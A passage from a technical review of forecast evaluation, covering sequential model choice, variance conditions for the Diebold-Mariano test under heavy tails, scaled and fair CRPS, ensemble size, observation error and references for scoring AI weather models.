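All these comparisons describe past performance, but users generally want to know which forecast to use next. Giacomini and Rossi propose a way to monitor an earlier conclusion as new data arrive. If two models performed equally well over the first T periods, the evaluator recalculates the test statistic on the longer record after every new period. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the threshold after t periods is

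√[2.7955² + log(t/T)]

It starts at 2.80 and reaches 2.92 when the record has doubled. Because each test uses the whole record, a recent change that follows a long period of equal performance may take a long time to detect.

Frazier and Poskitt treat the choice as a sequential problem. They start from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. In this test, an analyst compares two distributions and stops as soon as the likelihood ratio is high or low enough. With boundaries of 19 and 1/19, the chance of choosing wrongly is about 5% if one of the two distributions is true. If N(0, 1) is true and the alternative is N(0, 4), a decision takes about nine observations on average.

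In practice, both forecasts are usually wrong, so Frazier and Poskitt replace the likelihood ratio with one based on a scoring rule that suits the user's purpose. They prove that the procedure ends in finite time with probability 1, and they use generalised e-values to control the error probabilities. Their conditions on the data are weak, and the forecasts can come from rolling or discounted windows. In their simulations, the procedure had more power than common tests where those tests work badly. But a quick decision relies on a short stretch of data, and even a correct choice can become outdated.

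However we analyse the past, we still have to assume something about the future. Choosing the forecast with the best average performance over the whole record assumes that future conditions will resemble that record, while choosing the recent winner assumes that current conditions will last. Rossi's review suggests that both assumptions often fail in finance. Most of the models that had predicted US stock returns well, especially around the oil shock of the early 1970s, later did worse than a forecast of the historical average. Forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate based on interest rates seemed to beat a forecast of no change until about 1990, then lost their advantage.

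A forecasting method's success can even cause it to fail later. Rossi cites the economist Allan Timmermann's argument that other investors quickly adopt a method that predicts returns well, and their trading removes the pattern it relied on. Some trading rules did stop working soon after publication. Weather forecasts don't affect the weather in this way, so a good record is probably a better guide to their future accuracy, at least until someone changes the forecasting model.

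## Which variance has to be finite?

Ziel and Berk list finite variance beside stationarity and ergodicity, and they ask for it in both the forecasts and the variables being forecast. The Diebold-Mariano test needs something different. Its normal threshold comes from a central limit theorem for the score differences, and *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) states the requirement as

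0 < ω² < ∞

where ω² is the long-run variance of the score differences. Outcomes with infinite variance can meet this condition and outcomes with finite variance can violate it, depending on the score.

### From the outcome to the score difference

A difference between two Brier scores always lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is finite. The CRPS has no upper limit, but for two fixed forecasts F and G the difference does. Because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b),

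CRPS(F, y) − CRPS(G, y) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x)) (F(x) + G(x) − 2·1{y ≤ x}) dx

The second factor is always between −2 and 2, so the difference can't exceed twice the area between the two cumulative distributions, ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx, whatever the outcome. For N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), the area is √(2/π) = 0.80, so the bound is 1.6. The actual range is narrower. The wide forecast's CRPS is 0.23 higher when y is 0 and at most 0.56 lower when y is extreme.

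The logarithmic score has no such bound when the forecasts are normal. The score of N(m, s²) contains the term (y − m)²/(2s²). If both forecasts have the same variance, the y² terms cancel and the score difference is linear in y, so its variance is finite if the outcome's is. If the forecast variances differ, the score difference is quadratic in y, and its variance involves the fourth moment, E(Y⁴).

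| Score | The two fixed forecasts | Score difference for extreme y | Moment of the outcome that must be finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Any | Bounded | None |
| CRPS | Any with finite means | Bounded | None |
| Squared error | Different means | Linear | Second |
| Logarithmic | Normal, equal variances | Linear | Second |
| Logarithmic | Normal, unequal variances | Quadratic | Fourth |
| Logarithmic | Student t | At most logarithmic | Any positive order, however small |

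Suppose the outcomes are independent draws from a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a common stand-in for financial returns. Its variance is 3, but its tail density falls in proportion to 1/y⁴, so E(Y⁴) is infinite. The logarithmic score of N(0, 4) minus that of N(0, 1) is 0.693 − 0.375y², as before. This difference has a mean of −0.43, which favours the wide forecast, but its variance is infinite because E(Y⁴) is infinite.

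On the CRPS, the narrow forecast is better by 0.035 and the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.22. The Diebold-Mariano test works normally here, and about 300 outcomes give it a power of 80%. The two scores rank the forecasts in opposite order, so switching to the CRPS to get a finite variance also changes the question being tested.

### What an infinite variance does to the test

If the probability of a value beyond x falls in proportion to x^(−κ) when x is large, the variance is infinite for κ below 2. Squaring a variable halves κ, so in the example κ is 3 for the outcome but 1.5 for the logarithmic score difference.

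*Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) analyses the test when κ is between 1 and 2. The average still converges to its expected value, but the sum of n differences grows roughly like n^(1/κ) instead of √n. With κ = 1.5, the error of the average shrinks like 1/n^⅓, so halving it takes eight times as many outcomes instead of four. Dividing by an estimated standard deviation still gives a statistic with a limiting distribution, but it isn't normal, and it is skewed if extreme differences occur mostly on one side.

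With logarithmic scores, the extreme score differences often favour the same forecast. For the same t-distributed outcomes, N(0, 1) and N(0, 16.8) have equal expected logarithmic scores, so the null hypothesis is true. But N(0, 1) scores better whenever |y| is below 1.73, about 82% of the time, and loses by a lot on a few extreme outcomes. A record with fewer extremes than expected makes N(0, 1) look better and also makes the estimated variance too small. A formula in the paper implies that, in large samples, the test statistic then has a mean of about 0.76 in favour of N(0, 1), instead of zero.

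Frederiksen and colleagues simulated autocorrelated score differences with a true mean of zero and 90% of the extremes on one side. The table shows how often a 5% test rejected the true hypothesis. "Subsampling" is their alternative test.

| κ | Diebold-Mariano, n = 1,000 | Diebold-Mariano, n = 100,000 | Subsampling, n = 1,000 | Subsampling, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
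| 1.5 | 18.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.1 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 15.1% |

More data barely improves the standard test. When extremes were equally common on both sides, its rejection rate stayed between 3% and 8% for every κ, so skewness seems to cause most of the problem.

Subsampling replaces the normal threshold with one calculated from the record. The evaluator divides the sum of the score differences by the square root of the sum of their squares, then calculates the same ratio for every run of b consecutive periods. The test rejects if the ratio for the whole record lies outside the central 95% of the ratios for the short runs. Frederiksen and colleagues set b to 1.5√n, which is 47 periods for a record of 1,000. The method doesn't require an estimate of κ or of the long-run variance, and it had similar power to the standard test when the variance was finite. With κ near 1, it still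 requires far more data than most evaluators have.

### Forecasts that move with the outcome

The CRPS bound limits the score difference for one pair of forecasts. When the forecasts change every day, the area between their cumulative distribution functions changes too, and if that area has infinite variance, the score differences may also have infinite variance. For two normal forecasts with the same mean, the area is 0.80 times the gap between their standard deviations. Two volatility models that react differently to a market crash can therefore produce a very large CRPS difference in the weeks that follow.

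The same problem arises for quantile forecasts, whose usual score also grows only linearly with the error. Frederiksen and colleagues compared ten methods of forecasting the 5% quantile of daily changes in the South Korean won against the dollar, over 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025. Several were GARCH models, in which volatility depends on past returns. The score differences appeared to have infinite variance. Under the standard test, one GARCH-based model would have appeared to beat all nine rivals. With subsampling, none of the more sophisticated methods was significantly better than simple quantiles of the last few hundred days.

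The choice of score can reduce the problem. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, considers forecasts h of the variance of a return r, with r² standing in for the unobserved variance. Two of the scores are

- squared error, (r² − h)², and
- QLIKE, log h + r²/h, which apart from a constant is twice the logarithmic score of the forecast N(0, h).

For fixed forecasts, the squared-error and QLIKE loss differences are both linear in the squared return r², so both need a finite fourth moment of returns. But a volatility forecast h rises after large returns. The squared-error difference contains products of r² and h, which then behave like r⁴, so their variance involves r⁸. QLIKE divides r² by h instead. The 2006 version of Patton's paper therefore requires a finite eighth moment of returns under squared error, but only a moment of order slightly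 above four under QLIKE if the forecasts never fall below some positive level. Squared error also requires a finite fourth moment of the forecasts, while QLIKE requires only a moment of order slightly above 0.74.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and QLIKE may do better than they imply. If h follows the true volatility closely, r²/h depends mainly on the return relative to its volatility, which usually has much thinner tails than the return itself. In Patton's comparison of two forecasts for IBM shares over 2,500 days, only QLIKE gave a significant difference.

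### Expected scores also have to exist

The variance of a score difference matters only if the difference has an expected value. Waghmare and Ziegel require expected scores to exist but allow them to be infinite, and they define the CRPS for distributions with a finite mean. The Cauchy distribution, which is a t distribution with one degree of freedom, has no mean. If outcomes come from it, every normal forecast has an infinite expected CRPS, and a forecaster's average score does not converge to a finite value.

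Two forecasts can sometimes be compared even when their expected scores are infinite. The difference between the CRPS values of N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) is bounded, so it has a finite expected value even for Cauchy outcomes. The infinite part of each expected CRPS is the entropy, which is the same for both forecasts and cancels, and the divergences are finite. The difference between the forecasts' logarithmic scores, however, is quadratic in y, so its mean is infinite for Cauchy outcomes.

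For forecasts and outcomes with such heavy tails, Ziel and Berk refer to a version of the energy score with an exponent β between 0 and 2:

E‖X − y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β

It is strictly proper for every such β, as long as the moments of order β are finite. The standard choice is β = 1. With β = ½, the expected score is finite even for Cauchy forecasts and outcomes, but the score is less sensitive to large errors, so an error of 16 counts only four times as much as an error of 1. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, instead cap every distance in the CRPS at a constant c. The score is then bounded and remains proper, but errors larger than c carry no further penalty.

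When the score differences have no mean, a non-significant Diebold-Mariano result is nearly uninformative. Frederiksen and colleagues show that the statistic doesn't grow with the sample, and in their simulations the test rejected in fewer than 5% of samples at every sample size. This may affect real volatility comparisons. If stock returns have κ = 3, as some economists argue, then squared returns have κ = 1.5 and squared errors in forecasting them can have κ = 0.75, which is too low for a mean to exist.

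### When the variance is close to zero

The lower limit in 0 < ω² < ∞ excludes forecasts that become identical. Suppose the outcomes come from N(0, 1), a small model always states N(0, 1), and a larger one states N(m, 1), where m is the average of all outcomes so far. As m approaches zero, the two forecasts merge. If the evaluation begins after R outcomes and covers n forecasts, the total of the logarithmic score differences is approximately

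½ log((R + n)/R) + ½(A² − B²)

where A and B are standard normal variables. The variance of this total never exceeds about 1, however long the record becomes, whereas a central limit theorem needs it to grow in proportion to n. Dividing by an estimated standard deviation doesn't produce a standard normal statistic. A rolling window avoids this because m keeps a variance of 1/R, so the forecasts never merge.

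In a short record, the estimated variance can be close to zero even though the true variance is not. This can happen with interval forecasts when no outcome has yet fallen outside the intervals. If an outcome does so with probability p in each period, *Comparing tail forecasts* shows that the Diebold-Mariano test can favour the narrower interval with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ over n forecasts, even when that interval is not better. For p = 1%, this bound is 8% with 250 forecasts and 37% with 100. An unusually large test statistic from a short record is therefore a reason to check whether the individual score differences are nearly constant.

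### Finite but unequal variances

Even when every variance is finite, an average score may depend mostly on the periods with the largest variances. Bolin and Wallin consider two normally distributed outcomes, with standard deviations 0.1 and 1. Suppose forecaster A's only error is to double the smaller standard deviation, and forecaster B's only error is to overstate the larger one by 30%. The table gives the divergence from the truth, averaged over the two outcomes.

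| Score | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.0046 | 0.0055 |
| Logarithmic | 0.159 | 0.029 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.069 | 0.012 |

A scores better on the CRPS, although its relative error is much larger, because the CRPS divergence is proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome. Bolin and Wallin call a score *locally scale invariant* if a small error, proportional to the true standard deviation, adds the same expected penalty at every scale. Unlike the CRPS, the logarithmic score has this property. The CRPS ranking doesn't depend on the units, because converting every temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies all CRPS values by 1.8.

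Their *scaled CRPS*, with the sign reversed so that lower is better, is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term alone would reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, and the logarithm prevents that. To see why the score is proper, write H(F) for the forecast's entropy under the CRPS. Apart from constants, the scaled score is then CRPS(F, y)/H(F) + log H(F). Because the CRPS is proper, the expected value under the true distribution P is at least H(P)/H(F) + log H(F). That expression is lowest when H(F) = H(P), the value it takes when the forecaster states P. A skill score lacks this protection because it divides by a rival's realised score, which depends on the outcome.

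In one simulation, Bolin and Wallin generated 500 series of 600 values with changing volatility and counted how often each score was better for the correct model than for models with the wrong overall spread. The scaled CRPS and the logarithmic score did about equally well, and the CRPS did considerably worse. In an analysis of pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, leaving out about 20 segments with the highest expected counts cut the average CRPS by half.

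Giving more weight to uncertain cases is sometimes right. An error of 100 megawatts may cost a grid operator the same on a calm day as on a windy one, and the CRPS penalises it similarly on both. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where a scale-invariant score would give people in small counties more influence than people in large ones.

The scaled CRPS also has drawbacks. It is undefined for a forecast with no spread, such as a single number. Score differences are also no longer bounded, because the two forecasts' distances from y are divided by different amounts. For N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), the difference eventually grows by 0.44 for each unit of |y|, so its variance is finite only if the outcome's variance is. It is finite when the outcome follows a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, but not with 2.

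### Averaging over many series

The problem of scale is even more visible when one average covers thousands of sales series, some for products that sell once a month and others for products that sell a hundred times a day. A common solution is to divide each series' score by a scaling factor computed from its past data, such as its average level. This keeps the score proper because the factor is fixed before the outcomes are known and is the same for every forecaster. Another approach avoids scaling by ranking the forecasters on each series and averaging the ranks.

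Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, show that ranks can favour the wrong forecast however many series there are. They drew 100,000 test sets from N(0, 1) and scored the 99% quantiles of two forecasts, the correct one and a normal forecast with standard deviation 0.85. The wrong forecast scored better in 91% of the sets when each had four outcomes, 58% when each had 28, and 37% when each had 100. The average score favoured the correct forecast in all three cases.

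The wrong forecast's quantile is lower, at 1.98 instead of 2.33. The lower quantile has the smaller penalty when no outcome exceeds it, and most short test sets contain no such outcome. When one does occur, the penalty is large, but the forecast's rank doesn't reflect its size. For two forecasters, the average rank depends on which one wins more often, while propriety concerns the mean difference in score. The median score and the win rate have the same weakness. On the CRPS, whose differences are less skewed, the correct forecast came first by both average rank and average score.

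Corani and colleagues found the same conflict in data from the M5 forecasting competition, which cover 30,490 daily product sales series with 28 test days each. They compared a Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, which allows for more variation. For the 97.5% quantile, the Poisson had the better average rank when they used only a few test days, and the negative binomial did when they used more. For the 99.5% quantile, the Poisson had the better average rank even with all 28 days. The negative binomial had the better average scaled score in every case, with each of three scaling factors. Real data can't prove that the negative binomial is the right choice, but the trend in the ranks and earlier research on irregular demand both support it.

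They recommend the average scaled score, checked with at least two scaling factors, since some factors give too much influence to products that rarely sell. With so many series, even tiny differences in average scores tend to be statistically significant under the Diebold-Mariano test. Corani and colleagues suggest Bayesian tests that treat forecasts as practically equivalent when their scores differ by less than a threshold, so the evaluator must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

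## What changes when the forecast is only a sample or the observation is inexact?

The one-sample framework of Ziel and Berk assumes a complete forecast distribution and an exact outcome. In practice, many forecasts are only an *ensemble*, a finite set of simulated values. Many observations contain errors, are later revised or come from a model.

### Scoring an ensemble

A weather centre typically runs its model several dozen times from slightly different starting conditions, and each run gives one value for Tuesday's noon temperature. The simplest way to score M such values, x₁ to x_M, is to treat the forecast as a distribution that gives each of them a probability of 1/M. Its CRPS, in the form that Jordan and colleagues give, is

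(1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The forecast is now a sample too, which moves the problem towards the two-sample kind. The double sum covers all M² pairs, including the M pairs that match a value with itself and so have a distance of zero. This makes the second term too small on average, and the expected score exceeds the CRPS of the underlying distribution by

E|X − X′| / (2M)

For a correct forecast, the expected CRPS of the full distribution is ½E|X − X′|, and using M members instead raises it by exactly a fraction 1/M. If N(0, 1) is correct, the expected CRPS is 0.564 for the full distribution, 0.621 for ten members drawn from it (10% worse) and 0.575 for fifty (2% worse). Ensemble size alone can therefore reverse a ranking. Fifty members from a normal distribution with a standard deviation 50% too large have an expected score of 0.609, which is better than that of ten members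 from the correct distribution.

The excess grows with the spread of the ensemble, so it also rewards overconfidence, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) points out. The logarithmic score has the opposite bias. It needs a density, which the evaluator has to estimate from the members, for example by fitting a normal distribution. With few members, the fitted variance is sometimes far too small by chance, and the score penalises this heavily. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) found that the uncorrected logarithmic score, also called the ignorance score, favours ensembles that are too wide.

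The table shows the standard deviation that gives an ensemble the best expected score when the truth is N(0, 1) and the members are independent normal draws with mean 0.

| Members | Excess CRPS of a correct ensemble | Best standard deviation, CRPS | Best standard deviation, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0.69 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.96 | 1.02 |

### Fair scores

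The *fair* CRPS leaves out the pairs that match a member with itself, so it divides the double sum by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M². Suppose the members are 16, 18 and 20 °C and the outcome is 21 °C. The average distance to the outcome is 3, and the distances between members add up to 16, counting each pair twice. The standard score is 3 − 16/18 = 2.11, and the fair score is 3 − 16/12 = 1.67. If the members are independent draws from F, the expected fair score equals the CRPS of F for any number of members.

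The standard score measures how good these M values are as a forecast, while the fair score estimates how good an infinitely large ensemble from the same system would be. *STIPP* (2026), a study of weather forecasts for the French Alps, uses the fair score and interprets it this way. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on an AI weather model, uses the standard score because the model's ensemble starts from a limited set of analyses made with a physics-based model, and the paper does not assume that this set can be enlarged at will. The fair score seems preferable for comparing systems with different numbers of members, and the standard score for a user who will work directly with the members provided.

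The fair score fails if the members depend on each other. Suppose a post-processing method adjusts ten members so that their average always equals the forecast mean, while each member still follows the correct distribution N(0, 1). The members are then slightly further apart than independent draws would be, so the expected fair score is about 5% too low. A neural network that adjusts all the members together could learn to exploit this.

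*Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compared a 200-member ensemble that did not meet the condition with a rival that had only ten members. To equalise the sizes, it replaced the 200 members with ten of their quantiles. This probably favours the larger ensemble, because ten evenly spaced quantiles of a correct normal distribution raise the expected CRPS by 0.7% over that of the full distribution, while ten random draws raise it by 10%.

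*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) also describes a flaw in the fair CRPS. If every member but one equals the outcome, the score is zero wherever the last member lies. This matters most when developers train a model on the score, because training then does nothing to move that member towards the outcome. The paper describes an "almost fair" score for training, a weighted average of the fair and standard versions.

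### The link to two-sample tests

The divergence of the CRPS can be written with distances alone:

d(F, P) = E|X − Y| − ½E|X − X′| − ½E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the true distribution. In a two-sample problem, an analyst can estimate all three terms from the data. A forecast evaluator can't estimate the last term, the entropy, because each forecast has only one outcome, but dropping that term leaves the expected CRPS.

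Waghmare and Ziegel classify the CRPS as a *kernel score*. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two values are, and each suitable kernel gives a proper score:

S(F, y) = ½E k(X, X′) − E k(X, y)

Setting k(x, y) = −|x − y| gives the CRPS. The corresponding two-sample statistic is the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, which machine-learning researchers use to test whether two samples share a distribution:

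E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y)

This is twice the divergence of the kernel score. The choice between dividing by M² and by M(M − 1) arises there too and affects the bias in the same way. Removing the bias still leaves noise, so two ensembles drawn from the same distribution will usually get different scores on any given day.

### Approximations in time-series software

Machine-learning forecasts of time series also often come as samples. GluonTS, a widely used software library, estimates their CRPS from quantiles. For a quantile q at level κ, the *pinball loss* is κ(y − q) if the outcome y is above q and (1 − κ)(q − y) otherwise. The CRPS is twice the average of this loss over all levels from 0 to 1. The usual setting uses 100 samples and only nine levels, 0.1 to 0.9.

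*Fixing the Pitfalls of Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation by Kernel Quadrature* (Adachi, Fujisawa and Osborne, 2025) shows that more samples do not remove the error if the number of levels stays fixed. For a correct N(0, 1) forecast, the nine levels give an expected score of 0.617 instead of 0.564, even with unlimited samples. This is 9% too high because the omitted outer levels have the smallest losses.

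Adachi and colleagues compared the quantile method with another common estimator on a model whose CRPS has an exact formula. With fewer than about 1,000 samples, the quantile method was more accurate, which may explain why its default setting looks adequate. With more samples, its error stopped falling, while the other estimator, whose bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M for M samples, kept improving. The quantile method's errors at the default setting were roughly 0.01 to 0.1. Differences between models in a published benchmark were about 0.001 to 0.1, so they conclude that crude approximations can produce wrong rankings.

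But part of the error cancels when all models use the same levels. If N(0, 1) is correct and the rival forecast is N(0, 4), the nine levels give a score difference of 0.095, close to the exact 0.092. Rankings with a clear margin are therefore probably reliable. The approximation is riskier for close results, for models scored by different methods, and for errors in the outer tenths of a distribution, which nine levels cannot detect.

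Adachi and colleagues' own estimator removes the 1/M bias, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples rather than the square of that number. Using a finer grid is a simpler improvement. In an experiment in *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022), more than 20 levels and about 500 samples gave a very good approximation.

### Errors in the observation

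An inexact observation can make a correct forecast look too narrow. Suppose the true temperature, in suitable units, follows N(0, 1), and the thermometer adds an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The readings have a variance of 1.25, so about 14% of them fall outside the correct forecast's 90% interval, and the PIT histogram is U-shaped.

The error can also reverse a ranking. The correct forecast has an expected logarithmic score of 1.419 against the true temperature, and the wider forecast N(0, 1.5) has 1.455. Against the readings, the scores are 1.544 and 1.538, so the wider forecast ranks first. The score is still proper, but the distribution of the readings now gets the best expected score. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) describes the same problem for additive and multiplicative errors.

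One remedy is to add the measurement error to every forecast before scoring it. N(0, 1) becomes N(0, 1.25), which is the correct distribution for the readings. This requires knowing the full distribution of the error, which must be independent of the true value and the forecast.

Another remedy is to adjust the score so that, for any true value, its average over the observation error equals the score the forecast would have received against that value. For the logarithmic score of a normal forecast with mean m, subtracting the error variance, 0.25, from (y − m)² brings the expected score of the correct forecast back to 1.419. This adjustment requires only that the error has mean zero and a known variance, whatever the true value and the forecast.

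For yes-or-no events, the statistician Christopher Ferro derived a corrected Brier score in 2017. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, give the formula. Let r₀ be the probability that the data show an event that did not happen, and r₁ the probability that they miss one that did. The corrected score for a stated probability q is

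(q − y)² + r_y (2q − 1)(1 − 2y) / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

where r_y is r₀ if y = 0 and r₁ if y = 1. Suppose r₀ is 1%, r₁ is 20% and the forecast is 0.7. The penalty is −0.011 if the data show the event and 0.495 if they don't. When the event really happened, the data show it 80% of the time, so the expected penalty is 0.09, exactly what an error-free record would give. The uncorrected Brier score would average 0.17.

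Ferro's formula assumes that, given the truth, the error in the data is unrelated to the forecast. This assumption often fails for events such as "above 30 °C". A true temperature of 30.1 °C is easy to misclassify and likely to come with a forecast probability near one half. Wessel and colleagues therefore use an extension in which r₀ and r₁ depend on the stated probability. The extended formula still estimates the score against the truth without bias, but it is no longer proper.

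### Revised economic data

Statistical offices publish a first estimate of quarterly output within weeks or months and may revise it for years, so an evaluator has to decide which release counts as the outcome. The Bank of England's fan charts for output growth long covered past quarters as well as future ones, because revisions could still change the estimates for those quarters.

The effect of this choice depends on why the figures are revised. Suppose N(0, 1) is the correct forecast for the final figure, and revisions have a variance of 0.25.

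- If the first release is the final figure plus an unrelated error, its variance is 1.25, and 86% of first releases fall inside the forecast's 90% interval.
- If the first release is the best possible prediction of the final figure, the revisions contain only new information. The variance of the first release is then 0.75, and 94% of first releases fall inside the interval.

The same correct forecast looks too narrow in one case and too wide in the other, so adding an error variance to the forecast would be the wrong correction in the second case. Naming the release in advance avoids any assumption about the revisions, but the result then applies only to that release. An early release has the advantage of being unaffected by later changes in definitions, which no forecaster could have foreseen. In a simulated historical evaluation, the researcher also has to give the models the figures available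 at the time, since revised inputs contain information that real forecasters didn't have.

### Volatility proxies

In the 2011 version of the paper on volatility proxies, Patton identified the losses for which replacing the unobserved variance with a proxy, such as the squared return, does not change the expected ranking. Under mild conditions, they have the form

L(v, h) = a(h) + c(h)v + b(v)

where h is the variance forecast and v is the proxy, with a and c such that the expected loss is lowest when h is the true variance. The term b(v) cancels in a comparison and the rest is linear in v, so a proxy with the right expected value can replace the true variance, just as a yes-or-no outcome replaces a probability in Lai and colleagues' linear equivalents. Squared error and QLIKE both have this form.

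Other losses can give the best expected score to a variance forecast that is far from the true variance. If the return r is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the forecast h that minimises the expected absolute error |r² − h| is 0.45, the median of r². The forecast that minimises the expected squared error between |r| and √h is 0.64.

The proxy has to be right on average, given the information available when the forecast was made. It can be imprecise, but a precise proxy greatly reduces the number of days needed to tell forecasters apart. Suppose the true variance is always 1, and one forecaster states 1 while another states 1.2. With QLIKE and squared daily returns, the Diebold-Mariano test needs about 1,800 days for a power of 80%. If the proxy is instead the sum of 78 squared five-minute returns, and these returns are independent and normal, 23 days are enough. Real five-minute returns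 contain noise from trading, such as prices jumping between bid and ask quotes. This noise can bias the sum upwards, violating the one condition that Patton's result requires.

If the forecast is a distribution for the return itself, no proxy is necessary, because the return is observable.

### Reanalyses and weather stations

Evaluations of weather models often use a *reanalysis* as the outcome. A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather that uses a forecasting model to combine many kinds of observations into values on a regular grid. The most common one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It covers the whole globe, but it contains errors, and many AI weather models were trained on it. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) traces one temperature error in ERA5 to a cluster of stations that reported at non-standard times. Reproducing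 such an error would improve an AI model's score against ERA5.

*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) compares wind speed forecasts for 2016 to 2022 with both ERA5 and readings from 12 stations. The forecasts are single numbers, but the problem is the same for distributions. The table shows the root mean squared errors, in metres per second, of three forecasts: HRES, the European Centre's physics-based high-resolution forecast, and two AI models trained on ERA5.

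| Forecast | Against stations | Against ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.89 | 1.31 |
| GraphCast | 2.94 | 1.14 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2.96 | 1.24 |

HRES ranks first against the stations, by a small margin, and last against ERA5. ERA5's error against the stations is 2.71, nearly as large as the forecasts' errors. If a forecast's departures from ERA5 were unrelated to ERA5's errors, its squared error against the stations would equal ERA5's squared error plus the square of its difference from ERA5. For GraphCast this gives √(2.71² + 1.14²) = 2.94, which matches its actual error. For HRES it gives 3.01, above the actual 2.89, so some of its departures from ERA5 were probably improvements. The calculation is rough because the figures are averages over stations and the ERA5 comparison used fewer readings.

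FourCastNet 3 is also at a disadvantage in this comparison because Chen and colleagues scored one random member of its ensemble. In a large, calibrated ensemble, a random member has about twice the mean squared error of the ensemble mean.

Wessel and colleagues evaluated full ensembles on record heat over land in 2022, comparing two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They used three references:

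- **The European Centre's operational analysis**, the starting state of HRES. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a 24% better Brier score than the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen a 21% better one.
- **ERA5.** The physics-based ensemble was better at three days, but the AI models were better at three and a half.
- **5,778 weather stations.** WeatherNext 2 was 10% better at three days and 19% better at three and a half, and WeatherGen 7% and 16%.

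The two gridded references often differ on what happened. ERA5 contains 622,799 records for that year and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Both AI models were trained on the operational analysis. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the reverse pattern in 2020, when it was the best model against ERA5 and the worst against the operational analysis. The station result is the strongest evidence for the AI models because neither was trained directly on those readings, although both gridded datasets use them as input.

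Every ensemble also looks narrower when compared with station observations. Against the operational analysis, 9% to 17% of records were above every member of WeatherNext 2, and 39% to 45% were above every member of the physics-based ensemble. Against the stations, the figures were 50% to 52% for the two AI models and 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. A likely reason is that a thermometer measures one spot, while the forecast describes a grid cell more than 20 km across. This difference acts like a measurement error even if the thermometer is perfect.

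When Wessel and colleagues applied the corrected Brier score, the AI models scored better whichever gridded dataset they treated as the truth. But the correction estimates r₀ and r₁ from disagreements between the two datasets. Both datasets come from versions of the same forecasting model, so the correction can't detect errors they share.

The choice of reference does not always change the result. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found broadly consistent results under ERA5 and the operational analysis. Its method first statistically adjusts each model's output to the reference, which may remove many of the systematic differences that affect other comparisons.

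Forecasters can also train a model to predict the readings themselves. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) did this for temperature and humidity in *WeatherNext 3* and tested the model on stations they had left out of the training data. At short lead times, its CRPS for temperature was up to 30% better than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% better than the physics-based ensemble's.

For rain, the size of the improvement depended heavily on the reference. The model's CRPS was up to 60% better than that of the same two rivals when scored against a satellite product, 30% against ground radar and 10% against rain gauges. The satellite product was one of the model's training targets, so the 60% figure is the least independent. The gauge comparison used 24-hour totals instead of 6-hour ones, which may explain part of the gap.

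For wind, the improvement in CRPS was only about 5%. Rasp and colleagues note that wind readings are noisy. The noise raises every forecast's CRPS, so the improvement in forecasting the actual wind may be larger than 5%.
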